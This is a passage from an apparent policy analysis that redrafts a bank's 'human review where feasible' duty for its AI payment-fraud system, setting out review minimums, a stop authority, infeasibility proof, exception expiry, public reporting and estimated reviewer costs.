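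The strongest practical argument against a strict rule is that it could keep a useful system off the market. If the bank's AI stops far more fraud than its old software did, a law that made the AI too expensive to use would leave customers worse off. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by requiring less review but making that requirement firm. The GDPR does this for automated decisions based on a contract or consent by guaranteeing human intervention only to people who ask for it.

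### Redrafting the clause

The bank's original duty was to provide human review "where feasible". A stronger clause could add these terms, one at a time:

1. A person must review every payment the system blocks and a random 1% of those it clears.
2. The bank may not run the system unless it is doing those reviews and a named person can stop the system.
3. Beyond that minimum, the bank must provide whatever further review is feasible. Feasibility depends on what the bank could have built or bought when it designed the system or last changed it substantially.
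4. The bank must prove any claim of infeasibility with its own timings and test results.
5. For payments that nobody reviews, the bank must add safeguards that other laws do not already require.
6. Each exception ends after two years unless the bank proves its case again.
7. The bank must publish yearly totals of payments, reviews, changed decisions and exceptions.

The fixed minimum would cost the bank about $7.5 million a year and leave no dispute about whether it must review some payments. But a single percentage will suit some banks badly. A small bank that clears 1,000 payments a day would review only ten, too few to learn much quickly.

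Under the ban on running without oversight, the bank would have to process about half as many payments if half its reviewers were absent. This would hurt customers waiting for wages, so the law should give the bank a few days to catch up on reviewing the random sample and let it fall back on a simpler system. The named person would also need instructions on when to stop the system, which Knight Capital's staff lacked.

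If feasibility is judged at the design stage, the bank can no longer argue that its software cannot hold a payment. It might have to hold its 1,000 largest payments to new recipients each day, which would take 28 reviewers. It would also have to pay engineers to add the hold, which could be expensive in an old system. A transition period for systems that predate the law would be fair, as long as it ends.

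U.S. Bank got rid of awkward evidence by ending its tests. Under this clause, the bank must prove its case, so a bank without tests would lose the exception. The tests should include planted frauds. Testing costs money, and a small bank with a good case might lose the exception because of poor records.

The bank would still leave most payments unread, and the substitute safeguards would cover those payments. It could have 17 people read the 2,000 most doubtful cleared payments each day, and cap the total the system may send to newly opened accounts. Officials would sometimes disagree with the bank about whether a substitute was good enough, as grid regulators have found.

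The expiry date would make the bank check whether better tools had made more review feasible. The drawbacks are repeated paperwork and less certainty for a bank planning a system to last ten years.

Public totals would let customers and rivals see whether one bank claims far more exceptions than others. Criminals could exploit details such as the threshold for a hold, so the bank should give those only to the regulator. Htin would go further and have companies report major AI failures, and even near misses, to a central database.

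| Review under the new clause | Payments a day | Reviewers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked payments and the random sample | About 15,000 | 125 | $7.5 million |
| Largest payments to new recipients | 1,000 | 28 | $1.7 million |
| Most doubtful cleared payments | 2,000 | 17 | $1.0 million |
| Total | About 18,000 | 170 | $10.2 million |

The total is about 2% of the cost of reviewing every payment. It excludes engineering, testing and the extra staff needed to cover weekends and holidays. About 982,000 of the day's payments would go unread.
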